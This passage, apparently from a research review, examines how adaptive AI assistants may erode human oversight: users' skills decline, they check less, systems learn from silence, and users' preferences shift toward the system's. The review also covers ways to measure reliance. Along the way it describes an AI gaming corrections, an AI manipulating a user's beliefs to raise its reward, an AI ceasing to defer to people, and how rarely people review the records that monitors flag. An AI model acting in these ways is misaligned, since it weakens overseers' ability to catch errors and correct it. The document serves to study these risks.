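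Other studies are more reassuring, but weaker. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Pedersen and colleagues) followed doctors at a single centre from 2021 to 2023 and reported no decline in their unaided detection, but ordinary learning over three years could have masked a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better examinations, but it included only six doctors.

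Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, object to treating any such decline as a loss. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and put their effort elsewhere, as they did when calculators arrived. Van de Sande and colleagues call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading. That is a large exception for an overseer, because those are the times she needs to step in. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

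### People who learn with AI from the start

The doctors in Poland already had their skills, but Bainbridge's later generations would have to learn theirs while the system did the work. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles without AI, then let them ask for AI help, then tested them again without it. People asked more often when help cost less, and those who asked did worse on the final test. But people who were struggling had the most reason to ask, so the help may not have caused all of the difference.

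Much depends on how people use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Some programmers use AI in place of practice and others use it to practise better, and both can produce the same work while the AI is available. Yao compared the users' records with the entry lists of supervised contests that ban AI. The results were consistent with these contests admitting people who had used AI to support their practice and excluding those who had used it as a substitute.

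The clerk's successor could likewise approve 1,000 correct drafts a month without anyone knowing whether she could have coded them herself. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that this is a general weakness of usage data, which capture the use of existing skills far better than the formation of new ones. It reports that experiments have repeatedly found that AI improves immediate performance while later unaided ability stays flat or falls, though results vary widely with how the AI helps. The paper does not present this as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale.

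### Less checking and more missed errors

The second premise, that corrections fall partly because people check less, has good support over short periods from the flight simulation and the studies of recruiters and Volvo drivers. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees reported the same change with AI tools, checking at first and then stopping after seeing that the system did a good job. But none of these studies measured how office workers' checking changes over six months with an assistant that is learning their preferences.

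The third premise is that people who check less miss errors that matter. The two experiments with coding agents show that people miss serious errors, but give weaker evidence that a decline in checking is the reason. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. If all the testers had done as well as the early group, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. Most of the failure was therefore present almost from the start, though the testers may have formed the habit in earlier work with similar prompts.

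The same may not happen everywhere. Over 16 months, the call workers kept investigating the highest-risk cases even when the score indicated low risk. But the study did not examine whether they became more or less likely to override wrong scores during that time, and their tool did not adapt to them.

To test properly whether people still catch the errors that matter, researchers would have to plant both trivial and serious errors in people's ordinary work early in their use of an adaptive assistant, and again months later with the same people. They would also need a comparison group whose assistant did not adapt.

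## When the system learns from silence and the user adapts to the system

Most of the systems in these experiments did not learn from the people overseeing them. When someone in the 1993 flight simulation missed a malfunction, the automated routine continued as before. An adaptive assistant may treat a missed error as an example of what its user wants, and so repeat it. Months of reading the assistant's drafts may also change the user's idea of a good draft.

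### Learning from the absence of corrections

Roboticists have good reasons to treat silence as information. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) taught a one-tenth-scale car to drive while a person watched and took control when it went wrong. The training method treated the car's driving as good enough while the person left it alone, except for the last 15 steps before a takeover, which it treated as bad. It used the person's driving after the takeover as a demonstration to copy.

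Counting silence as approval improved the car's driving. When the researchers trained it only on takeovers, it learned to avoid collisions but weaved from side to side, because most of its examples were jerky recoveries. Training it on the stretches without takeovers as well made its steering nearly 40% less jerky. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) takes a similar approach. It models when people intervene, so that a robot can learn from both takeovers and their absence and needs only a handful of takeovers.

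Spencer and colleagues' method depends on the person stepping in as soon as the car's behaviour is no longer good enough. In simulation, a supervisor who tolerated too much gave the car almost no feedback, and it failed to learn. The researchers did not study supervisors who are inconsistent or who change how they intervene as the system improves, leaving both cases for later work, and a clerk who opens fewer drafts each month fits both.

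Suppose the assistant codes all 20 courier bills in a month as office expenses. The clerk opens three, changes them to cost of sales, and approves the other 17 unread. If the developer trains the assistant on the finished entries, it gets 17 examples of the wrong code and three of the right one. Even if each correction counted as much as five approvals, the wrong code would still outweigh the right one, 17 to 15. The assistant will probably code next month's courier bills as office expenses too, and with more confidence.

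The same thing happens across her whole queue. If the assistant gets 10% of drafts wrong and her catch rate falls from 80% to 15%, the share of errors among the drafts she leaves unchanged rises from about 2% to almost 9%. Training can often cope with that many errors if they are scattered at random, but these are systematic because the assistant tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of bill.

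Even reliable interventions may not reveal what a person wants. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) observes that an intervention shows that a behaviour should stop but not what should replace it. Methods that only try to avoid interventions therefore assume that the only way to avoid them is to do the job properly. But if the clerk in an accounts office seldom bothers to change bills coded as "general expenses", an assistant trained only to avoid corrections could code every doubtful bill that way. She would make fewer corrections, and the company would know less about where its money went.

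### Evidence of harm

Mitchell and colleagues argue that learning from approvals could also make a system harder to oversee. A tired overseer may approve a confident summary more readily than a detailed one. If developers train on those approvals, the system will produce more summaries that are easy to skim, and the overseer will have even less reason to look closely. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval stops being a sign of careful scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential feedback loop and do not measure it.

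The closest thing to an observed case comes from simulated driving. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied late takeovers. They asked supervisors to tolerate larger mistakes as the car improved, to imitate growing trust. The supervisors were also sometimes late without being asked, some because they didn't react in time and others because they waited to see whether the car would recover by itself.

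In Zhu and colleagues' tests on a simulated highway, a car trained with Spencer and colleagues' method drove the fastest but crashed or left the road in every run. A method that ignored silence failed in 85% of runs. Zhu and colleagues' own method, in which supervisors rated on a four-point scale how late each takeover had been, failed in 34%. They explain that Spencer and colleagues' method was too optimistic because it counted situations as safe if the supervisors had tolerated them.

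The other two tasks showed no such harm. At a roundabout, the method that learned from silence failed in 30% of runs, compared with 36% for the one that ignored it, and at an intersection the two had almost the same failure rate. Something besides silence may also have contributed to the highway result, because Zhu and colleagues' own method failed in 99% of highway runs when they removed a part of its training that kept its estimates of danger realistic.

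In a further test with a simulated humanoid robot, the amount of data stayed the same and only the delay before a software expert stepped in varied. The robot scored 4,165 with prompt interventions and 3,343 with very late ones. This robot didn't learn from silence, so late intervention does some damage by itself, probably because late interventions show the robot how to recover from a bad situation but not how to avoid it.

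Researchers have observed harm from learning from late interventions only in simulation, and only on some tasks. The clerk's problem is also different, because she misses many errors entirely rather than correcting them late. The claim that these missed errors would make an office assistant worse is still an inference, though a fairly simple one.

### Why an assistant may stop asking

An assistant could rely less on silence by asking the clerk about doubtful cases. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a machine designed to benefit a person should give that person the chance to stop it.

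The robot in their game can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for an answer. Call the action's value to the person u. The person knows u, but the robot has only a range of estimates. If it waits, a rational person allows the action when u is positive and switches the robot off when u is negative, which is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(u, 0)], where E means the average over the robot's estimates. If the robot doesn't ask, it does best to act when the average of u is positive and switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[u], 0). The gain from deferring to the person is the difference between the two:

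E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

If the person is rational, this gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose the assistant is considering an early payment that earns a £10 discount if the payment is right and costs £20 if it is wrong, perhaps because the goods were faulty. If the assistant estimates an 80% chance that the payment is right, paying at once is worth £8 minus £4, or £4 on average. Asking the clerk, who allows the good payments and blocks the bad ones, is worth £8, so asking gains £4. If the chance is 98%, paying at once is worth £9.40 and asking is worth £9.80, so asking gains only 40p.

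In an extended version of the game, a clerk reads one request in ten and approves the rest unread. If the system has an 80% chance of being right, asking her is worth £8 when she reads the request and £4 when she doesn't. The average is £4.40, so the gain is again 40p.

| Chance the payment is right | Requests she reads | Value of paying at once | Value of asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
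| 80% | All | £4.00 | £8.00 | £4.00 |
| 98% | All | £9.40 | £9.80 | £0.40 |
| 80% | One in ten | £4.00 | £4.40 | £0.40 |
| 98% | One in ten | £9.40 | £9.44 | £0.04 |

The game puts no cost on asking. If every request cost 50p in interruption and delay, whether or not the clerk read it, asking would be worthwhile only when the assistant was unsure and the clerk was attentive. Asking looks pointless both when the system is confident and when the person is inattentive, but the system may be right to stop only in the first case. When the clerk is inattentive, a fifth of the payments are still bad, and she could prevent those losses by reading the requests.

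The assistant may be unable to tell which situation it is in. If 80 of every 100 payments are right and the clerk reads only one request in ten, she approves the 80 good payments and 18 of the 20 bad ones, for an approval rate of 98%. An assistant that treated every approval as evidence that the payment was right would estimate its own accuracy at 98% and stop asking. It would then stop receiving the occasional rejections that might have corrected its estimate.

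Asking is also less valuable when people intervene wrongly. At 98%, an attentive clerk who mistakenly blocked about 4% of the good payments would cancel the whole gain. The recruiters with the better AI in Dell'Acqua's experiment wrongly overruled it more often than that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human irrationality and any robot beliefs.

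Making the assistant less sure of itself would lead it to ask more, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an underconfident agent is ineffective, while an overconfident one is hard to correct. They assume that the robot faces a single decision and that the person's values stay fixed. Neither assumption is likely to hold over six months with an adaptive assistant.

### Suggestions that change the writer

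The clerk could also make fewer corrections because she has come to accept drafts she would once have called wrong, even if the system is no better and she checks as carefully as before. The best evidence that software can change people's standards in this way comes from research on writing.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The researchers gave the others an assistant that suggested how to continue their text and was set to favour one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media was good, and an assistant with the opposite slant had a similar effect in the other direction.

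These people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Those who finished fastest moved furthest towards the assistant's view, but those who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences also moved towards it.

In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant thought social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Most of them didn't notice the slant. Even when the assistant contradicted their opinion, only 30% considered its suggestions unbalanced, and about 20% thought it had influenced their argument. The survey came soon after the writing, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

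In early trials, when people argued strongly against the assistant's assigned view, its suggestions began to shift towards their view, so the researchers added hidden instructions to keep the suggestions in line with the assigned one. An ordinary assistant would have drifted towards the writer's view. The experiment therefore shows how far an assistant with a fixed view can move people, and probably exaggerates the effect of one that adapts.

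Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested an assistant that had no deliberate slant. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about a favourite food, celebrity and festival and to compose an email to a manager. Some received suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The suggestions leaned towards pizza, sushi and Christmas, and the Indian participants who received them wrote more like Americans, even when describing their own food and festivals.

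People accepted 9.2% of the suggestions they saw in the first third of a task and 15.9% in the last third. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the assistant became more useful as it had more text to work from, and it did adapt to Indian subjects once the writer had introduced one. Someone who begins an essay with Diwali will get suggestions about Diwali and have less to reject. But someone who planned to write about Diwali and accepts "Christmas" instead will also get suggestions that fit the text, and may reject just as few, so a rising acceptance rate doesn't show whether the assistant adapted to the writer or the writer adapted to the assistant.

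Intervening didn't fully protect people either. Indian participants changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their tasks, and their essays still moved towards American style. (The Americans did so in 59.4%. Agarwal and colleagues call this difference significant, but their own resampling shows that a gap this small could easily arise by chance.)

The experiment also shows that an ignored suggestion may mean little. Of the suggestions people rejected, they dismissed 68.8% within half a second, usually by carrying on typing, so they may not have read them. A system that learned from these rejections would learn partly from how fast people type.

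Longer suggestions may affect writers in ways that a log of acceptances would miss. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which suggested phrases shaped writers' thinking more than single words did, even when the writers didn't use the phrases. It proposes a tool that makes writers build the assistant's reply themselves from short suggestions. In its example, the tool offers "revolutionized", "presents" and "is" to a writer revising a book description, who picks "presents" to avoid exaggerating.

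These experiments each lasted minutes, and none used an assistant that learned about its user from one day to the next. They show that suggestions can change what people write and think, but they don't measure the effect of using a closely fitted assistant for months. Such an assistant might influence its user less, because it mostly suggests what she would have written anyway, or more, if she stops examining its suggestions.

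### When changing the user raises the score

An assistant rewarded for every accepted draft can increase its reward by learning the clerk's preferences, but it would gain just as much if her preferences moved towards its drafts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem mathematically.

Designers usually represent what a person wants as a reward function, a rule that gives each action a score, and assume it stays the same. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The same action may get different scores from the same person at different times, and the designer has to choose which scores count.

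Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first showing at −100, but that showing turns him into a believer, and he then scores each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will be ahead by the third showing, so over any period at least that long, its best strategy is to convert him. It would do so without aiming to deceive him, because Bob gives higher scores once he is converted.

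Using only Bob's original scores doesn't reliably solve this. If he already believed the theories when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him believing them and draw him back if he began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking him again periodically may not help, because a believer will say he wants to go on believing. The clerk's assistant could cause a mild version of lock-in by holding her to the codes she preferred in her first month, after she has learned better ones.

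Having the system plan less far ahead isn't a complete remedy either. It prevents the system from persuading the user gradually, but a system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even if that makes the user trust it less later. The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each one either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many situations.

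These results describe the best strategy for a given objective, which a real assistant may never find. The clerk's assistant can also get its drafts accepted much more easily by coding the invoices properly than by changing her preferences. The incentive to change them would be strongest where they are hard to learn but easy to shift.

### Conversations that people rate highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such effects in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Conversations seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, for example when someone repeatedly asks the AI to make moral judgements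 for her. A language model rated the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed delusions or supplied invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. People appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some of the people who did so had sent messages the AI wrote for them and later expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following advice won't return to the conversation to say so.

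About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Coding invoices is closer to software development than to relationships, so the study gives little reason to worry about the clerk's accounts, though it would be more relevant if she also used the assistant to write to her partner.

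In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. People give these ratings before they know how things will turn out, so a developer who trained on them would reward some conversations that people later regret. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. It sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, although its developers had trained it to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers.

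Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. The models had changed, but the kinds of people who chose to leave ratings, or how much they trusted AI, may have changed too. The high ratings may also reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

### A wish met and a wish shaped

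People have always acquired tastes from their tools and the people around them. A cook who buys a wok starts to prefer food fried quickly, and a clerk who moves to a new firm soon finds its way of coding natural. We still regard these preferences as their own. If a waiter brings a regular customer her usual coffee before she asks, she gets what she wanted and loses nothing by not having to ask. On this view, an assistant that correctly anticipates what the clerk wants is carrying out her wishes, and her silence is a sign that it has succeeded.

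Much of this is right, and the researchers who worry about influence accept part of it. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing people is the purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to an AI, changing one's habits or losing a skill isn't disempowering in itself. They compare it to losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS.

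The comparison with ordinary tools is limited, because a wok doesn't change according to which meals its owner praises. Mitchell and colleagues consider the related objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions for her to authorise. If she no longer examines those actions, she has fewer chances to notice that her preferences have changed.

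Suppose the clerk changed every courier bill from "office expense" to "cost of sales" in the first month, but by the sixth month she approves "office expense" every time. The company may have stopped delivering goods to customers, in which case the assistant's suggestion matches a change she would have made anyway. Or the assistant may have shown her a company policy that treats small deliveries as overheads, and she agreed with it. Or she may have seen "office expense" so often that it now looks normal. Her corrections fall to zero in all three cases.

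Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how the person's preferences would have developed without the system. By this test, the assistant didn't influence her if the company's business changed. It did in the other two cases, including the one where it taught her something true. The test therefore identifies influence but doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. It is also hard to apply to one person, because nobody can observe what she would have wanted without the assistant. An employer could get an approximate answer by comparing clerks who use the assistant with similar clerks who code by hand, much as Jakesch and colleagues compared their writers.

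Under a stricter test, also from Carroll and colleagues, a system's effect is unambiguously desirable only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no system. The effect on the clerk who learned the policy might pass, since her earlier self also wanted the accounts to follow company rules. The effect on Bob fails because his unconverted self would object. But the test can be too demanding to use. When people change their minds for good reasons, their earlier selves would often have objected, and in some of Carroll and colleagues' examples only a system that does nothing would pass.

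Another test is to ask whether she would still accept her new preference if she knew how she had come by it. The clerk who had simply got used to "office expense" would probably change her mind once somebody pointed this out, while the one who had read the policy would not. Most of the writers in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment couldn't have answered, because they hadn't noticed any influence. The test also fails if the influence is deep enough, since converted Bob might learn exactly how the system converted him and be grateful.

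The difference affects whether she can still correct the assistant. A person who would step in if things went wrong has what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls virtual control, but she can't correct an error she no longer sees as one. Company policy and tax law provide a standard for courier bills that an auditor can apply and that the assistant can't change by repetition. Someone whose assistant writes their personal messages has no such outside standard, and would have to write a few themselves to see whether they still sounded the same.

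## Measuring reliance and the quality of oversight

An auditor with the company's rulebook can work out whether the clerk should have changed a courier bill. Most measures of reliance on AI take less work than an audit because they only count how often a person accepts the system's output.

### Agreement, switching and time

Suppose the clerk codes 200 invoices by herself, then sees the assistant's code for each one and makes a final choice. They agree on 170 from the start. Of the other 30, the assistant is right on 20 and she is right on 10. She switches to the assistant's code on 15 of the 20 it got right and 4 of the 10 it got wrong.

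The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the system's, which for the clerk is 189 out of 200, or 94.5%. The override rate is the remaining share, 5.5%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switching rate as the number of times a person switches to the system's answer divided by the number of initial disagreements. For the clerk, that is 19 out of 30, or 63%.

None of these rates depends on who was right. If she had switched on 9 of the 20 and on all of the other 10, all three rates would be the same, but she would have had 21 wrong codes among the disagreements instead of 9. In ordinary use, where the assistant drafts first, the override rate is the intervention rate, which was about 2% in all three versions of her sixth month.

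When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the AI's:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose the clerk has to estimate an electricity bill that hasn't arrived by the end of the month. She guesses £1,000, the assistant suggests £1,400, and she settles on £1,300, so the weight is 300 ÷ 400, or 0.75. The measure is the same whether the bill turns out to be £1,390, which means she gave the advice slightly too little weight, or £1,050, which means she gave it far too much.

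Review time is easy to log, and very short times are informative, since a clerk who approves 30 invoices in a minute can't have read them. Longer times are harder to interpret. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Using review time as a target would be worse than just measuring it. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, they leave speed out of the score because the fastest candidate is always the one who sends the AI's output without reading it.

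### Good and bad changes of mind

Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures it with two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was initially wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was initially right and the advice was wrong.

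RAIR = times the person switched to the right advice ÷ times she was wrong and the advice was right

RSR = times the person kept her right answer ÷ times she was right and the advice was wrong

The clerk's RAIR is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and her RSR is 6 out of 10, or 60%. In the version where she switched in 9 of the 20 cases and all 10 of the others, her RAIR would be 45% and her RSR 0%. The ratios differ between the two versions even though the agreement and switching rates are the same.

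Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews, saw an AI's verdict on each and could then change their answer. The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI.

| | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% |
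| Verdict with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% |

Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But an RSR of 71.9% means that people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, nearly as often as they switched to right advice (29.6%). Someone who changed their answer in three of every ten disagreements, without considering which answer was better, would have scored almost the same, so neither ratio means much without the other. With the highlighted words, the gap between switching to right and wrong advice grew to about eight percentage points, so people may have become slightly more discerning.

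RAIR and RSR also leave out every case where the person and the AI agreed at first, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. This matters for a system that learns from its user. If the assistant picks up the clerk's mistakes, the two will agree on more wrong codes, and those errors won't affect either ratio.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

A person can follow an AI too often overall, or follow it the right number of times but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance conflates these two problems. The paper defines the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, then compares the person's results with those of an ideally rational person who has the same information.

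Suppose the clerk and the assistant disagree on 100 invoices, and one of them is right each time. The assistant is right on 90% of the 50 routine invoices but only 20% of the 50 unusual ones. The clerk follows it on 40 of the routine invoices and 30 of the unusual ones, so her reliance level is 70%.

| How she might decide | Expected right codes |
|---|---|
| Always follow the assistant (the baseline, R₀) | 55 |
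| Follow it on all routine invoices and no unusual ones (the benchmark, R) | 85 |
| Follow it on 70 invoices, chosen as well as possible (Rₘ) | 73 |
| What she actually does (B) | 59 |

Good judgement could add at most 30 right codes to the baseline. Guo and colleagues divide what she fails to gain into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀) = 12 ÷ 30 = 40%

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀) = 14 ÷ 30 = 47%

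She loses 40% of the possible gain by following the assistant too often (the reliance loss) and 47% by following it on the wrong invoices (the discrimination loss). She achieves the remaining 13%. Telling her how accurate the assistant is might reduce the reliance loss, but she would have to learn which invoices it gets wrong to reduce the discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues used the distinction to reinterpret an experiment in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

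However, the ideal decision-maker's performance is hard to calculate. When every case is different, a benchmark fitted to the results benefits from hindsight and may exaggerate how well anyone could have done. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

### Sensitivity and willingness to correct

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose measuring oversight with signal detection theory. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, which is how readily that person reports an error given the same evidence. They would apply it to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, though someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

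In the theory, each draft gives the clerk some impression that something is wrong. Wrong drafts give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. She makes a change when the impression passes her threshold. The standard version assumes that the impressions from right and wrong drafts form two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far her threshold lies above the midpoint between them. In terms of her catch rate, h, and false-correction rate, f:

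d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(2%) is −2.05. In the first month, h was 80% and f was 2%, so her d′ was 0.84 + 2.05, or about 2.9, and her criterion was about 0.6.

| | h | f | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month one | 80% | 2% | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Month six: better system | 80% | 1% | 3.2 | 0.7 |
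| Month six: less checking | 15% | 0.5% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Month six: both | 40% | 0.4% | 2.4 | 1.5 |

The log contains about 20 corrections in every version of the sixth month, but d′ and c distinguish the versions. When the clerk checks less, her d′ falls from 2.9 to 1.5, so her changes depend less on whether a draft is wrong. Her criterion, c, rises from 0.6 to 1.8, so she needs much stronger signs of an error before she acts. If only the criterion had changed, she would still have caught 36% of the errors.

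The lower d′ doesn't mean she has lost that much skill, because the theory assumes she looks at every draft and she opened only one in four. In the drafts she opened, she caught 60% of errors and wrongly changed 2% of correct drafts, which gives a d′ of 2.3 and a criterion of 0.9. Most of the change in both numbers comes from drafts she never opened. A company that uses these measures should therefore calculate them separately for opened drafts.

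A higher criterion can also be reasonable. Peh and colleagues give the rule for the best threshold. The clerk should change a draft when her impression is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong draft as from a right one, where:

β = (share of drafts that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (cost of a needless change ÷ gain from catching an error)

If a needless change costs £20 and catching an error saves £400, β is 0.45 when the assistant gets 10% of drafts wrong and 3.95 when it gets 1.25% wrong. Dividing the natural logarithm of β by d′ gives the criterion. For a clerk with a d′ of 2.9, the best criterion rises from about −0.3 to 0.5 as the assistant improves, so she should become less ready to change its drafts. But a criterion of 1.8 is far too high if the error rate is still 10%.

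Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that an AI's recommendations can change people's criterion, which is how much evidence they need to say that something is present, without affecting their accuracy. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI but got no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, while those who only explored the evidence had about the same criterion as people working alone.

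In two of the three groups with recommendations, the criterion fell further between the first ten puzzles and the last ten. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but did not differ in their criterion. But the participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, so this is weak evidence about professionals.

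### When the agent acts first

Calculating a switching rate, weight of advice, RAIR, RSR or Guo and colleagues' reliance level requires knowing what the person would have decided without the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 had people decide before they saw the advice. The invoice assistant fills in the code before the clerk opens the bill, so there is no first decision to compare with her final one.

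She could code every invoice before seeing the assistant's draft, but that would duplicate the assistant's work. It might also make her more careful than usual. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing" among the methods that have improved reliance. It makes people think harder about a problem before or while they get help. It would be more practical for her to code a random 50 invoices a month without seeing the drafts. But if she and the assistant disagree on 5% of them, only two or three invoices a month can be used to calculate RAIR and RSR.

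Even a sample may not help when an agent works in many steps. Its tenth action depends on the nine before it, so the clerk can't form an independent view of the tenth unless she has done the first nine herself.

Researchers have therefore begun to use other measures for agents. Baumann and colleagues calculate how much of the code written by a coding agent remains in the code that developers save. The figure is 59.4%, or 65.4% if they leave out code that the agent itself replaced. Researchers can calculate both figures without a prior human decision, but the figures also include code that developers saved without reading.

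Another approach measures how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes one such measure, called READY, and reports results for two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. One needed 39.2% review and the other 29.6% to reach the same 76% reliability target. An office that used such a figure for planning would still need to know how many errors its own reviewers catch.

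People may review only a tiny share of an agent's activity. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates from Anthropic's disclosures that automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of the company's internal agents' work each week, and that people review about 50 of these. The monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, so people see about one record in a million, or fewer.

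Reading a low share of the records isn't necessarily careless if the monitors flag the right 50. But those 50 can't show what the monitors missed, so someone would also have to read a random sample of unflagged records. If a sample of 50 contained no problems, that would establish only that fewer than about 6% of unflagged records had one, with 95% confidence, which could still mean a great many problems among tens of millions of records.

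### Planting known errors

The clerk's manager can estimate her catch rate without a prior decision by seeding errors in her drafts and counting how many she corrects. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, lists the detection rate for seeded errors as a measure of oversight, alongside approvals per hour, time spent on each approval and override rate. Pistillo and colleagues propose seeding flaws in the work of AI companies' agents and measuring how long people take to review and fix that work.

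Planting errors is useful mainly because a good system makes so few of its own. If the assistant gets 0.5% of drafts wrong, it makes about five errors in a month. If the manager somehow knows about all five and the clerk caught four, her catch rate looks like 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to over 99%. To estimate a catch rate of about 80% to within ten points, he would need about 60 errors, which would take a year to accumulate, and by then an adaptive assistant would be making different mistakes.

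Small samples can also make the signal detection measure d′ infinite. This happens if the clerk catches five errors out of five, because z(100%) is infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

Seeding gives the manager more errors to work with, but his estimate is still imprecise unless he plants many. Suppose, as in one version of the sixth month, that the assistant has improved and the clerk also checks less. She corrects 16 real errors and misses 24. The manager plants 20 errors and she catches 8, so he correctly estimates her catch rate at 40%. But the confidence interval is 19% to 64%, so she could have missed anywhere from 9 to 68 real errors. If he plants 100 and she catches 40, the range for missed errors narrows to 16 to 37.

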